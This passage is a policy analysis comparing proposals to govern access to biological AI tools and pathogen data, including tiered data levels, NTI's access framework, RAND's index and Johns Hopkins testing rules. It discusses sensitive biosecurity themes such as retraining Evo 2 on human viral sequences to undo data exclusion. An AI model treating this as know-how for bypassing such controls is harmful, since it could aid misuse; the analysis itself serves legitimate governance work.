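BDL-0 data would stay open. Pannu guessed that this level would hold about 99% of biological data, but said nobody tracks such datasets well enough to give a real figure. Volume is also a poor guide to value. She said that GenBank, the US government's public sequence archive, holds more than 40 petabytes, while the protein structures behind AlphaFold take up less than one terabyte.

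A model could learn from BDL-1 data the general make-up of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus). The data show what the viruses look like but not which differences between them matter, so the checks are light. Pannu says a user needs an account and some evidence of being a legitimate researcher.

From BDL-2 upward the data are mostly functional, meaning they connect a virus's sequence or proteins to what the virus does. BDL-2 covers animal diseases and traits such as the ability to cross between species or escape diagnostic tests. BDL-3 covers viruses that threaten people and adds traits that governments already watch for in laboratory research, such as virulence and resistance to vaccines. A researcher would have to explain what model they meant to build and why. BDL-4 is for data on changes that have already made a virus more dangerous than its natural forms,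 because a model could learn about enhancement directly from them. Bloomfield and colleagues do not explain how BDL-4 "pre-screening" would differ from the approval required at BDL-3.

All four restricted levels concern viruses, so new data on toxins and bacteria would fall into BDL-0. Leaving out toxins fits the Center's view that their harm is self-limited. Leaving out bacteria is harder to explain, since plague is a bacterial disease.

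Many of the security measures are ordinary ones from banking or corporate computing, but some at the top levels are not ready for use. Bloomfield and colleagues note that watermarks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data, and that recognizing users by how they type takes months of records. At BDL-3, their table also lists confidential computing, which runs calculations inside protected hardware so that even system administrators can't see the data. They concede that keeping data hidden this way throughout a research project is an unsolved problem and may be impossible.

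The more practical control at BDL-3 and BDL-4 is the trusted research environment, where approved users send their code to the data and only checked results leave. England's OpenSAFELY works this way with health records, and Pannu said it covers 95% of the population. Bloomfield and colleagues would add a biosecurity check on results before they leave. They acknowledge that existing examples don't involve large AI training runs, which might require special computing clusters or a deal with a big cloud company.

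### Evidence that withholding data weakens a model

The evidence comes mainly from Evo 2 and ESM3. ESM3 did worse on viral proteins when its makers withheld related sequences. Evo 2's makers left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of its training data, and the model then performed poorly at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect people. Bloomfield and colleagues report that the models did worse, but not by how much. Pannu, who worked on Evo 2, said its performance on tasks involving the withheld data was "effectively random".

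The ESM3 result is easier to interpret because it compares two versions of the model. The Evo 2 team had no such pair and compared the model's performance on viral tasks with its performance on other tasks, so part of the gap could be because viral tasks are harder. A later experiment makes that less likely. Several of Bloomfield's co-authors trained Evo 2 further on sequences from viruses that infect people, and it became better at predicting unseen sequences of the same kind and which variants of the COVID-19 virus escape immunity.

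That experiment supports the premise, but it also shows how easily others can undo a developer's voluntary exclusion of data, as did the adaptation of the first Evo model. Pannu told Axios that this is why the data themselves need controls. The OpenFold result suggests that some models can also fill gaps in their training data without help.

A bigger problem is that the virus experiments withheld or added BDL-1 data, so they don't test whether the functional data behind the higher levels would add much more. Bloomfield and colleagues assume it would because cells and organisms are complex and noisy, which should make it hard for a model to work out a virus's behavior from its genome alone. They acknowledge this assumption and point out that several models already predict how well a virus will do from sequences alone. If large models can learn enough from sequences, the framework would need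 revision, which would be awkward because sequences are the most abundant kind of data and a great many are already public.

Bloomfield and colleagues call their levels hypotheses and want researchers to test them by training models with and without particular datasets. Testing the upper levels would mean deliberately training the more capable model, presumably inside a trusted research environment.

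### Whether a model inherits the restrictions on its data

The restrictions on the top two levels of data are meant to extend to models trained on them. Pannu said that a model trained on BDL-3 or BDL-4 data should be shared only in a secure way, because publishing it would defeat the purpose of protecting the data. Bloomfield and colleagues make this a rule for trusted research environments, whose operators should bar the export of raw weights for models trained on "high-hazard content". That would rule out full release, even to a well-qualified scientist at another university.

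In the same paper, Bloomfield and colleagues also mention safety evaluations "before model extraction" and safeguards that developers would agree to use in deployment, so some models could leave the environment. Perhaps the ban applies to the most hazardous data and the conditions apply to the rest, but they don't tie "high-hazard" to a numbered level. They also don't specify whether a developer could offer a restricted model through an API, or to whom.

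Release conditions are even less settled for models trained on BDL-1 or BDL-2 data, because Pannu's rule does not cover these models and the paper sets no conditions for them. A developer might reasonably conclude that a user who passed an identity check to get the data could publish the weights of a model trained on it.

Pannu's rule is harder to apply to models trained on mixed data. Suppose a laboratory trains a protein model on ten million sequences, of which 2,000 come from a BDL-3 dataset. Read literally, the rule requires secure sharing for the whole model, although the 2,000 sequences may have made no measurable difference. Classifying a model by its training data is easy, because a reviewer only has to read a list of datasets. It would be fairer to the developer to consider how the restricted data affected the model, but that would require the tests of finished models that Johns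 Hopkins is still asking the government to build. Bloomfield and colleagues do not explicitly choose either approach, set a minimum quantity of restricted data, or explain whether a model would become free to publish if officials later lifted the restrictions on its data.

Data levels could make it easier to release other models openly. Fewer tools would count as "readily" modifiable under the Johns Hopkins guideline on weights if people could not easily get the data needed to modify them. Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to reduce both worries about open models and the need for complex safeguards in some of them.

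*The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that closed datasets leave outsiders uncertain about what a model can do. A scientist without access to the data could not retrain a BDL-3 model to check its makers' claims, although the operator of the environment would know which datasets the makers had used.

### Who would classify the data

Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board with experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics. The Board would set which virus families, traits and quantities of data belong at each level, and would revisit these rules regularly. The scientist in charge of a project would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the more worrying experiments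 itself. Scientists could appeal to an independent body.

The deadline and the right of appeal are meant to address complaints about earlier oversight. Committees at the National Institutes of Health, the main US funder of medical research, control access to human genetic data and can take months to decide on a request. Scientists have found some of their decisions arbitrary and almost impossible to appeal. The Board's rules would also cover private companies.

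Scientists have an incentive to give a dataset a low level, because a high one makes the data harder to share and slower to use. To counter this, Bloomfield and colleagues propose outside review and rules clear enough to leave little room for local judgment. They think regulating this field entirely through scientists' own institutions would probably be inappropriate, but an institutional committee may still be the first to check a colleague's choice. A regional committee would be more independent.

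The definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 are not clear yet either. They use the phrase "reasonably anticipated", which Bloomfield and colleagues criticize in a federal policy because scientists cannot apply it consistently. That policy covers experiments that can be "reasonably anticipated" to make a pathogen more infectious. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the Board would have to replace their definitions with objective ones. Until it did, a scientist who preferred the lower of two levels could usually make a case for it.

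Congress would also fund a shared research environment that small laboratories could use, with fees covering some of the running costs. Pannu would rather have universities or large collaborations run such environments to government standards, because researchers have been unhappy with some government-run ones. If Congress is slow, Bloomfield and colleagues want NIH and similar agencies abroad to issue first versions of the rules themselves, as NIH did for research on human subjects. Those versions would probably apply only to scientists the agencies fund.

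Bloomfield and colleagues think the system can last only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. The podcast discussion *Why Data Governance Is the Key to AI Biosecurity* (Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield, 2026) argues for starting in the United States because American laboratories generate most of the data that would fall into the higher levels.

### Data that are already public

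The levels would apply only to new data. Pannu considers it impossible to scrub existing datasets from the internet, and not worth the effort. She expects the important data to come later, because several organizations are about to spend heavily on datasets made for AI. Her examples include the OpenAI Foundation and the Genesis Mission, a White House program to train AI on scientific data. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* lists projects already under way, including a CEPI knowledge base to help prepare for an unknown disease.

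The obvious objection is that a malicious developer could use the old data. It is strongest at BDL-1, where registering for next year's virus sequences would add paperwork for little protection if last year's could still be downloaded freely, though scientists who already register with GISAID might hardly notice the change. Functional data are scarcer and more expensive to produce, so controlling new data could keep a large part of the eventual supply from anonymous users. This reply depends on the untested assumption that functional data matter most.

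Pannu is concerned with small groups and lone actors. She thinks even minor barriers would help against them, because anyone can now download most data anonymously. She doubts that states would want a pandemic virus as a weapon, because they could not target it or easily protect their own people. Some well-resourced groups could pay for their own experiments, so the controls would only add cost and delay for them.

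### Research during an outbreak

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), written by a University of Virginia academic a month after their *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, examines the hardest case for such controls. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how it attaches to human cells, and vaccine makers had used the results to choose their candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that functional data might have been classified as BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

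Under the proposal, expert panels could lift restrictions during an outbreak, and Bloomfield and colleagues want policymakers to remove them for any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. But the restrictions might be lifted too late. In January 2020, for example, nobody knew how far the COVID-19 virus would spread, and a panel might not have met yet.

By Pannu's account, designing the vaccine on a computer was very fast, and trials, regulation and distribution took much longer. A two-week wait for data would be small beside the whole effort, but it would come near the start and could delay every later step by the same amount. The designers also relied on earlier research on the first SARS virus, which had shown them which protein to target. An outbreak exception would come too late for that kind of preparation. Scientists would need approval to use restricted data on a future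 virus's relatives for years before an outbreak, unless a panel had opened those data as well.

As with a full release, officials could not recall the data once the outbreak ended. The post points out that the biosecurity case for restricting data is strongest when open access matters most, and it asks for an exception that doesn't require committees to deliberate while a virus spreads. A panel could partly meet this request by deciding in advance which events would open which data, and by giving vaccine developers standing approval before any outbreak.

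### Reactions and an existing government practice

Other biosecurity specialists have backed tiers for data without adopting these particular levels, including RAND's Steph Guerra in her August interview with Axios. NTI's Jaime Yassif argues that data controls should be tiered, with security to match each tier, rather than all or nothing. She considers it unresolved whether managing access to data on human pathogens would be enough, or whether controls would have to cover much broader sets of biological data.

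The UK Health Security Agency (UKHSA) had a related procedure before the proposal appeared. UKHSA's *pathogen genomic data sharing*, updated in August 2025, describes the risk assessment it carries out before releasing pathogen genomes to the public or to trusted research environments. Specialists in the pathogen assess biosecurity and privacy risks, and a multidisciplinary group ratifies the assessment. The agency reviews data it holds itself, which is much easier than overseeing every laboratory in a country, but its procedure shows that a public body can fit a biosecurity check into routine data sharing.

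## The same models under each proposal

The five proposals attach their grades to different things, so a model can have a clear grade under one proposal and none under another.

| Proposal | What it grades | Trigger | Grades | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTI's managed access framework | A tool | How far the tool could contribute to listed misuse scenarios, plus three aggravating factors | 4 levels | Stricter user checks at each level, with lighter ones for API access |
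| Global Risk Index | A published tool | Misuse-relevant capabilities combined with maturity and availability | 3 colors | Red: deeper testing. Amber: case-by-case follow-up. Green: nothing for now |
| RAND's risk score | An attempt by one kind of actor to change a virus | The severity of the change and what the actor could achieve; no threshold | A score without bands | Nothing until someone sets a threshold |
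| Johns Hopkins testing proposal | A tool's capabilities | In 2024, a claimed capability of concern, sensitive data or over 10^23 operations. In 2025, a definition that CAISI would write | None, only a line between open and restricted release | A test, then no public weights if the tool shows a capability of concern |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | A new dataset | The virus family and what the data reveal about it | 5 levels | Stricter checks on people who want the data, and secure sharing of models trained on the top two levels |

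A developer who wants to know which users may have a finished model will find a full answer only in NTI's row.

### Three invented models

Suppose three university groups have each trained a model and would like to publish its weights.

- **The protein model** learned from public protein sequences across all of life. Training took 5 × 10^23 operations, and nobody has made any of its designs in a laboratory.
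- **The vector model** learned from genomes of adeno-associated virus, the gene-therapy carrier, and from its makers' new measurements. It designs variants that get past existing immunity, and it doesn't work for other viruses.
- **The pathogen predictor** learned from new laboratory measurements of how variants of a dangerous human virus behave. It estimates the effects of changes and writes no sequences.

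The vector model and the pathogen predictor each took about 10^21 operations. Nobody at the three organizations has rated these models, so the results below are an interpretation of the published proposals. The interpretation is most reliable for NTI, because the models closely resemble examples that Carter and Butchello give. "No answer" marks each point that a proposal leaves open.

| Proposal | Protein model | Vector model | Pathogen predictor |
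|---|---|---|---|
| NTI's managed access framework | Level 2. Weights after an affiliation check, API for anyone | Level 3. Weights after checks on identity and scientific standing, API after an affiliation check | Level 4. Weights for a specific project, API for users with a reason |
| Global Risk Index | Probably Green in the laboratory, possibly worse once public. No answer on who may have it | Perhaps Amber, possibly worse once public. No answer on who may have it | Amber or Red, depending on availability. No answer on who may have it |
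| RAND's risk score | Many scores. No answer on what they trigger, or on uses that don't involve viruses | Probably low severity, since the virus is not known to cause disease. No answer on what the score triggers | Probably the highest scores. No answer on what they trigger |
| Johns Hopkins testing proposal | 2024: test, because of its size. 2025: no answer yet | 2024: probably test, because of its makers' claims. 2025: no answer yet | 2024: test, because of its data. 2025: no answer yet. No answer on who may have a restricted copy |
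| Biosecurity Data Levels | No restriction, since the data are already public | BDL-1 for new genomes. No clear answer on the immunity data, and none on releasing the model | BDL-3 or BDL-4. Secure sharing only. No answer on API access |

The proposals differ most on the protein model. Under NTI's framework, its makers would require users to register before getting the weights. Under the 2024 Johns Hopkins rule, they would test the model and could post the weights publicly if the tests found nothing. A strict official could still block the release by treating the model as readily modifiable. The data levels would not restrict the model, while the index might give it a worse color simply because its makers had posted it.

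If the model's developers then showed in a laboratory that some of its designs worked, NTI's level and the index's maturity rating might both rise. The data levels would not change, and under the Johns Hopkins rule the result would matter only if it amounted to a capability of concern.

For the vector model, NTI's framework is probably the strictest. The model would probably pass the Johns Hopkins tests, leaving its makers free to publish, because it works only on a virus not known to cause disease. The data levels are harder to apply because they depend partly on virus family. Adeno-associated virus belongs to the same family as parvovirus B19, a common cause of childhood rashes, so a literal reading could put measurements of immune escape in the harmless virus at BDL-3. The proposed Pathogen Data Board would presumably make an exception, but it doesn't exist, whereas the January definitions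 of NTI's levels already deal with the case.

All the proposals that reach a result treat the pathogen predictor as the most worrying of the three models, but they differ on access for outside scientists. NTI would let a virologist with a suitable project have a copy, whereas the data-level proposal would probably keep the weights inside a trusted research environment. A developer could satisfy both by using Carter and Butchello's intermediate option, a protected system that blocks downloads.

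The predictor's result also depends on its pathogen being a virus. If the measurements came from a dangerous bacterium, NTI's level 4 would still fit, but the data would fall into BDL-0 and RAND's score would not apply.

### Where the proposals agree

All three organizations expect most tools or data to stay open. The index rated about half of its tools Green, Johns Hopkins expects its rules not to affect the vast majority of tools, and the data levels would restrict only a small share of data. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance*, by a University of Virginia academic, describes NTI's framework as keeping nearly all tools open. That is true only if most tools are level 1 or if a tool behind a registration form still counts as open. Carter and Butchello write that many tools add little risk, but they don't estimate how many are at level 1.

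The proposals also treat new data on pathogens as a reason for concern. Such data can raise a tool's level under NTI's proposal, trigger a test under Johns Hopkins's, and determine the grade under the data levels. One of Carter and Butchello's interviewees described biological AI tools as a condensed form of their training data, and the need to manage access to data came up in all six case studies. Axios reported that RAND's August strategy covers datasets as well as tools. The Global Risk Index is the exception, since neither of its two ratings is for data, although assessors may consider the training data when they judge capability.

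Hosting a tool behind an API is the usual compromise between publishing it and keeping it closed. NTI gives API access a separate column, and Johns Hopkins lists it as one restriction that officials could impose after a bad test result. The data-level proposal relies on the research environment instead and doesn't settle what role APIs would have.

### Where they part

The organizations disagree most about the protein model, because they differ on whether a general foundation model needs restrictions for what others might turn it into. NTI would check users' affiliations before handing over the weights, even if nobody had tested the model's designs. Johns Hopkins would wait for a test result or evidence that the model is easy to modify before restricting it. The data-level proposal aims to make the question less pressing by limiting the data needed to modify such a model.

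They also disagree about availability. The index counts it as part of a tool's rating, whereas NTI's framework uses the rating to determine availability. *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, an early 2026 article in the AI news outlet Transformer, reports that RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience found no correlation between whether a tool is open source and how easily someone could misuse it. If that is right, developers have not consistently held back their more hazardous tools, which strengthens NTI's case for linking access to hazard. A composite color would also hide information, because a reader could not infer a tool's availability from its potential for misuse, or the reverse.

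The last difference is whether compliance would be compulsory. NTI and the index's assessors rely on persuasion, while the two Johns Hopkins proposals would need a legislature or regulator to take full effect. RAND's score could be used either way. A laboratory with the pathogen predictor could therefore ignore NTI's level 4 without breaking any rule, but would be legally bound if Congress adopted the Johns Hopkins proposals.

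### How much the agreement counts

The three organizations' agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had reached their conclusions separately, because they have worked together for years. NTI's misuse scenarios come from the index, whose lead author, Toby Webster, also commented on NTI's framework and co-wrote the data-level paper. Allison Berke of RAND, who also co-wrote that paper, contributed to NTI's project and is on the team for RAND's planned Observatory. NTI also lists Sana Zakaria, who co-wrote the index, among its participants, along with Jassi Pannu and Moritz Hanke of Johns Hopkins. The Observatory's team includes a "Mortiz Hanke", who is probably the same person.

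In an earlier *Nature* commentary, *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024), three Johns Hopkins researchers and two from RAND urged governments to work out which risks deserve most attention and what adequate testing would involve.

RAND and NTI then held a workshop in Paris on 11 February 2025, alongside an international AI summit. About 25 people from governments, companies and research institutions attended, according to RAND's page on the workshop, after filling in questionnaires beforehand. One of the three sessions covered risk thresholds and how to respond to them. *Biosecurity Governance Across Uncertain Artificial Intelligence Futures* (Attal-Juncqua, Mahoney and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants favored "if–then" thresholds, under which a developer takes a precaution agreed in advance if its tool shows a particular, measurable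 ability. Participants thought this would work even where nobody could put a figure on the overall risk. Zakaria also co-wrote this paper.

The index, NTI's framework, RAND's score and the data levels all came out after the Paris workshop, and none of them contains a finished threshold of this kind. The idea had broad support at the workshop, but the "if" condition has proved hard to define.

Because the proposals share authors, their agreement on misuse scenarios should count roughly once. Such overlap is expected in a field as small as biosecurity, and it doesn't make the proposals wrong. Their agreement on pathogen data has better support, because the ESM3 and Evo 2 experiments provide some evidence that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Their disagreement over general foundation models may be more informative, because it is unlikely to be a misunderstanding among people who know each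 other's work this well.

### The objection that the evidence is too thin

Some researchers doubt that there is enough evidence to grade these tools. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues reviewed the published research in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (December 2024). Most of the 13 authors work at AI companies or in university research on AI. They knew of no case in which someone had used a biological AI tool to cause real harm, and concluded that existing tools posed no immediate risk.

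Peppin and colleagues noted that even AlphaFold, probably the field's greatest success, gave drug designers a worse starting point than laboratory structures did. Its predictions also don't account for conditions such as temperature and acidity. Like Moulange and colleagues, Peppin and colleagues thought the danger would come mainly from states and other sophisticated groups. They expected the tools to improve slowly and irregularly because good data on pathogens are scarce.

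Peppin and colleagues call it irresponsible to dismiss the risk, and they want more attention on models built for biology. But they object to rules that require assessments nobody has validated. This objection applies most to the Johns Hopkins proposal for compulsory tests and to NTI's levels, which developers assign by judgment. It applies less to RAND's index, since a Red rating mostly calls for the kind of research that Peppin and colleagues want.

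The evidence since then is mixed. The working AI-designed viruses that Zakaria described go beyond what Peppin and colleagues' review would lead a reader to expect. But experts made these viruses, which infect bacteria, not people. NTI's spring 2026 scan of the field found "steady, incremental progress" in the tools.

The evidence on people without training is mostly about chatbots. Transformer describes a trial by the nonprofit Active Site in which 153 novices tried five laboratory tasks, some with a leading chatbot from mid-2025 and some with only the internet. Between 5% and 7% of each group finished the three core tasks, and the chatbots made no significant difference. Yet OpenAI's o3 model beat 94% of expert virologists on a question-answering test of laboratory troubleshooting. Good answers evidently weren't enough to enable beginners to do the work in 2025, though newer chatbots may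 do better.

Biological design tools are harder for beginners to use than chatbots. A Transformer writer with a doctorate in neuroscience looked up a half-remembered protein in AlphaFold's database and struggled to make sense of the results. Richard Moulange of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience told Transformer that he expects this obstacle to shrink within a few years, as people send their questions to AI agents that run the specialized tools and explain the output in plain language. AI companies are studying this possibility too. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools*, a brief published in July 2026 by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, covers the risks of combining agents with these tools. Carter and Butchello's interviewees had already pointed out that an advantage of an API with basic user checks is that chatbots and other automated programs are less likely to reach the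 tool.

One reply to the objection is that a record of harm may take decades to build up. Steph Batalis of Georgetown University told Transformer that there have been fewer than a couple of dozen biological attacks in history, whereas computer security researchers can study a huge number of attempts. If AI tools contributed to one attack every ten years on average, about 60% of five-year periods would still pass without one. The absence of misuse so far is therefore what one would expect if the tools were harmless, but it would also be unsurprising if they were moderately dangerous.

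But the rarity of attacks also supports the skeptics. American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates a year in the biological and biomedical sciences, and almost none of those graduates has ever attacked anyone. If lack of motive prevents most attacks, a better design tool changes little. David Manheim, who runs a nonprofit concerned with long-term risks, told Transformer that most of what would reduce biological risk has nothing to do with AI, and Batalis thought basic gaps in biosecurity deserved the money first. Screening DNA orders was the example most often raised. A funder with a limited budget should take this argument about priorities seriously before paying for a new access platform.

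A stronger reply starts from Peppin and colleagues' own conclusion that the harm is a future risk. A full release is permanent, so the weights would still be public if AI agents or automated laboratories later made the model easier to use. The counterargument is that better tools will probably be available by then, so an old model may add nothing.

Peppin and colleagues recommend measuring how much a tool adds to what people can already get, which would help to settle such cases. NTI's levels don't depend on this directly, although the factor for new data comes close, because a model with unique data may have unique abilities. The comparison favors releasing the invented protein model. The smallest version of ESM3 is already free to download, and another untested model of similar ability would give a misuser little that is new, so even a registration form is hard to justify on the present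 evidence. The pathogen predictor, however, contains measurements that nobody outside its laboratory has. Few scientists need a copy, the checks would be a small burden in total, and a mistaken release would be permanent, so the case for restricting it is good even though nobody has yet misused such a model.

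## Who judges, and what a developer's own assessment counts for

Suppose the developers of the hypothetical pathogen predictor decided that it belonged at NTI's level 2 instead of level 4. Nobody could overrule them under NTI's framework. RAND Europe's assessors might rate the model Red once it was public, but they could not make the developers act. Under the Johns Hopkins testing proposal, a government agency could order a test and stop the developers from posting the weights.

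| Proposal | Who judges | What the developer's own assessment counts for | Who can overrule it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NTI's managed access framework | The developer, ideally with biosecurity experts | It decides the level | Nobody |
| Global Risk Index | Researchers at RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience | Nothing, although they rely on the developer's publications | The assessors ignore it, but their color binds nobody |
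| Johns Hopkins testing proposal | A government agency, using independent tests | One input | The agency |
| Biosecurity Data Levels | The scientist, then a committee, and the Pathogen Data Board for the most worrying work | A first proposal | The committee or the Board, subject to appeal |

Under NTI's framework, a platform that hosts other people's tools could still give a second opinion on a tool's level. Carter and Butchello want platforms to help developers with security, licences and user checks, but don't ask them to review the level. A platform could presumably turn away a tool whose level looked too low, but the developer could then post it elsewhere. Funders have more leverage. At one of the US national laboratories in the case studies, funders generally decide whom to vet, and the laboratory vets them.

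RAND Europe's assessors did not need the developers' opinions, and a developer could hardly contest a rating that stays secret. RAND also plans a calculator for self-assessment but does not explain which rating should count if the calculator's differs from the experts'.

In the Johns Hopkins proposal, the developer's claims matter most at the start, because a claimed capability of concern is a reason to test the tool. The agency could restrict a tool that its developer considered harmless, but it could not make a cautious developer publish. The pressure to publish comes from journals, funders and other scientists, as it did with AlphaFold 3.

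### AlphaFold 3, ESM3 and Evo 2

Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024 and explained the same day why it considered the release safe. *Our approach to biosecurity for AlphaFold 3* (Griffin, Howard and colleagues, 2024) reports that an in-house responsibility team assessed the likely risks and benefits with the model's developers and outside experts, and that an internal council reviewed the assessment. Over the course of AlphaFold's development, the company consulted more than 50 experts in fields from virology to national security. It also compared AlphaFold 3 with what scientists already had, including a public archive that contains protein structures from viruses and other pathogens.

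Griffin and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold 3 did not materially increase risk compared with other leading structure predictors that were readily available. They also noted that it predicts structures and does not design new proteins. Their assessment goes far beyond what most developers do, but readers can't check it because the paper gives only its steps and conclusion. It does not name the experts, report whether any of them objected, or say how large an increase would be material.

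Comparing a new tool with existing ones makes sense, since a tool that adds nothing does little harm. But each release raises the baseline for the next comparison. If every new tool made some harmful task 10% easier than the last one did, and every developer judged 10% immaterial, the task would be about 2.6 times easier after ten releases, without anyone having approved the total change.

Google DeepMind let scientists use most of AlphaFold 3's abilities for free on a server, where it blocked a small number of viral protein sequences to test screening. Biosecurity may have had little to do with the other limits on access. ASBMB's *Why AlphaFold3 needs to be open source*, an opinion piece, says the editor-in-chief of *Nature* appeared to give biosecurity and ethics as the reason for publishing the paper without the code. Google DeepMind itself never explicitly gave that reason. When it gave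 way to its critics, it offered the weights only to noncommercial scientists. Business interests probably explain that condition better than biosecurity does, since a drug company's chemist is not obviously more dangerous than a university's.

In its announcement of the model, now on Biohub's website as *ESM3*, EvolutionaryScale promised to evaluate the risk of its models rigorously before deploying them, take precautions, and keep governments and civil society informed. *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*, the documentation for the smallest version, lists some of the precautions. The developers removed data related to viruses, along with some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents and toxins. They also filtered potentially harmful keywords from the part of the model that deals with protein function.

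According to the news site The Decoder, the team said that experts had tested the model for safety and found that the benefits of release outweighed the risks. The announcement names no experts and gives no test results, although the developers published their comparison of versions trained with and without the sensitive sequences. For the larger versions, the company said it would give API access first to people with the most potential to advance science and create useful tools. This criterion tests merit and may not reveal much about who applicants are or what else they might do.

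The model card asked users of the small version to agree to noncommercial use only, but EvolutionaryScale's website later offered it under an MIT licence. Rosetta Commons' *Biohub releases open source models that utilize evolution* (2026) reports that Biohub, a nonprofit research organization started by Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, has since recruited the team and released updated ESM models as open source. The hazard may not have changed, but a developer's release policy can change with its licence or its employer. When the developer is the only judge, nobody else is responsible for checking whether the old assessment still holds.

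Jassi Pannu, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, worked on Evo 2. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* lists it as one of the few biology-specific models whose developers report both a risk assessment and tests for risky abilities before release. The developers checked that leaving viral genomes out of the training data had weakened the model, then published the weights for anyone to download. They tested only the version they released, which other scientists later retrained on viral sequences. Researchers working with Scale AI found that filtering training data may not remove all harmful knowledge from a model of this kind.

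The three developers also answered different questions. Google DeepMind asked whether AlphaFold 3 added to the risk from existing tools. ESM3's experts weighed benefits against risks. Evo 2's makers checked whether excluding data had made the model weak in the areas that worried them. A model that helped vaccine designers a great deal and misusers a little could pass ESM3's test and fail AlphaFold 3's. All three assessments ended in some form of release, but that doesn't prove the judges were lenient, because a developer who found a model too hazardous might never announce it.

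### How few developers report an assessment

These three are exceptions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the often repeated figure that 3% of 375 biological AI tools had any safeguard. The figure comes from Villalobos and Atanasov's *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (2025), which gives it less exactly, as fewer than 3% of more than 360 models. Their sample favored recent models at the frontier of capability, scale or scientific impact, so it doesn't represent the whole field. They also noted that the most capable models, such as ESM3 and AlphaFold 3, tend to have more safeguards.

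Epoch AI's newer survey covers 1,196 models released since September 2024 and found safeguards in a similar share, 3.2%. But that sample includes the leading language models, 95% of which have safeguards. Among the other models the share is 1.4%, or roughly 17 models. For about a third of those 17, the developers filtered the training data.

The survey also found that only 2.5% of the models, about 30, had a documented risk assessment before release. Leading language models made up 60% of those, which leaves about a dozen biology-specific models, or 1% of all the models surveyed.

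The true number is probably somewhat higher. A language model extracted the details from most of the papers, and Epoch AI's staff checked by hand every safeguard it reported. That check would have caught false reports but not safeguards the model missed. Even so, in its framework, NTI would ask most developers to start a practice that hardly any of them document now.

About one in five of the models (253) are adaptations of an existing model. Under NTI's framework, whoever adapted each one would have to assess the new version, since the original developer assessed a different model.

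### Judges who are neither developer nor government

One alternative is for the developer to judge the hazard and someone else to vet the users. Microsoft did something close to this after its researchers tested how well DNA order screening handles AI-designed sequences. The team decided that some of its data and tools could be misused. Before choosing what to share, the company consulted government agencies, international biosecurity organizations and policy experts. According to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, some wanted full transparency so that others could reproduce and extend the work, and some urged restraint.

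The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS) now handles requests for the sensitive material, in tiers. IBBIS is not fully independent of the study, because Tessa Alexanian of IBBIS co-wrote it. The arrangement also covers only one study's output and would be much harder to run for hundreds of tools with thousands of users.

CEPI, the vaccine funder, would judge tools on a larger scale, because its planned AI system would include tools and data from many developers. Carter and Olsen expect risk assessments and safeguards for the models in that system, so developers would face outside review before their tools were included. CEPI could not stop a developer from posting the same tool elsewhere, though. It also has an interest in the outcome of these reviews because it wants to develop vaccines faster, but it does not depend on any one tool being popular.

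Participants at CEPI's Nairobi workshop wanted representative, transparent bodies to oversee decisions about which users and institutions to trust. CEPI is still working out the system's governance, so it is unclear who would settle a dispute over a tool's risk. The plan also includes an autonomous software agent that could monitor the whole system and flag possible risks. Carter co-wrote both this plan and NTI's framework, so the two are not independent endorsements of tiered access.

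A third proposal divides the work of judging users between the user's employer and the host of the model. In *Know Your Scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) borrow from the "know your customer" rules for banks, which must verify their customers' identities and refuse those under sanctions. They think present methods cannot reliably predict whether a designed protein is dangerous, so they propose judging the user instead. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives a related reason to look outside the model, which is that biological foundation models cannot assess a user's intent or refuse a request.

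Under this proposal, a scientist applies through her university or company, which confirms who she is and vouches for her purpose. The host decides which institutions to trust and demands more of them for riskier models. It also screens the outputs and watches for use that doesn't match the stated purpose. In Feldman and colleagues' example, a researcher working on influenza vaccines may well produce designs that resemble viral proteins, and a reviewer would let the work continue. The same designs from someone who claimed to study mitochondrial genomes would prompt further questions. People, not software, would decide whether to suspend a user.

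Institutions would have a reason to be careful, because one that repeatedly vouched for problem users could lose access for everyone who works there. Hosts could also share a list of those they had excluded. That would stop a banned user from moving to another host, but it would spread one host's mistaken bans to the others.

Feldman and colleagues say this needs no new law. The main difficulty is that it depends on hosting. Epoch AI found that only 3.8% of the models it examined were available solely through an API, so hosts could monitor the use of very few tools unless developers changed how they release them. The host would also set the requirements according to the model's risk, and because the host is often the developer, developers would often be assessing their own models. Universities create most of the publicly documented models, and a university that hosted its own would both judge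 the model's risk and vouch for its own staff as users. Scientists without an institution would need one to sponsor them, whereas NTI would let them query a level 2 tool without giving a name.

Outside testing is more common for general-purpose AI than for biological design tools. In April 2026 SecureBio, a biosecurity group, published its tests of an OpenAI model and noted that it had not systematically checked whether the safeguards would withstand a determined user. Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wants AI regulation funded by industry, staffed by technical experts and overseen by the US government. He was speaking about AI in general, and it's unclear whether the system would cover a tool like AlphaFold. Industry funding would bring back some of the conflict of interest that an outside judge is supposed to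 remove.

### The developer as judge

Developers have an advantage in timing because they are usually the only ones who have the model while the release decision is still open. The ESM3 and Evo 2 teams, for example, could test the effect of leaving out data before anyone else had seen the models. RAND Europe's assessors worked from published descriptions, so their ratings mostly came after the decisions they might have influenced. Developers also know what went into the training data and which experiments failed, much of which is never published.

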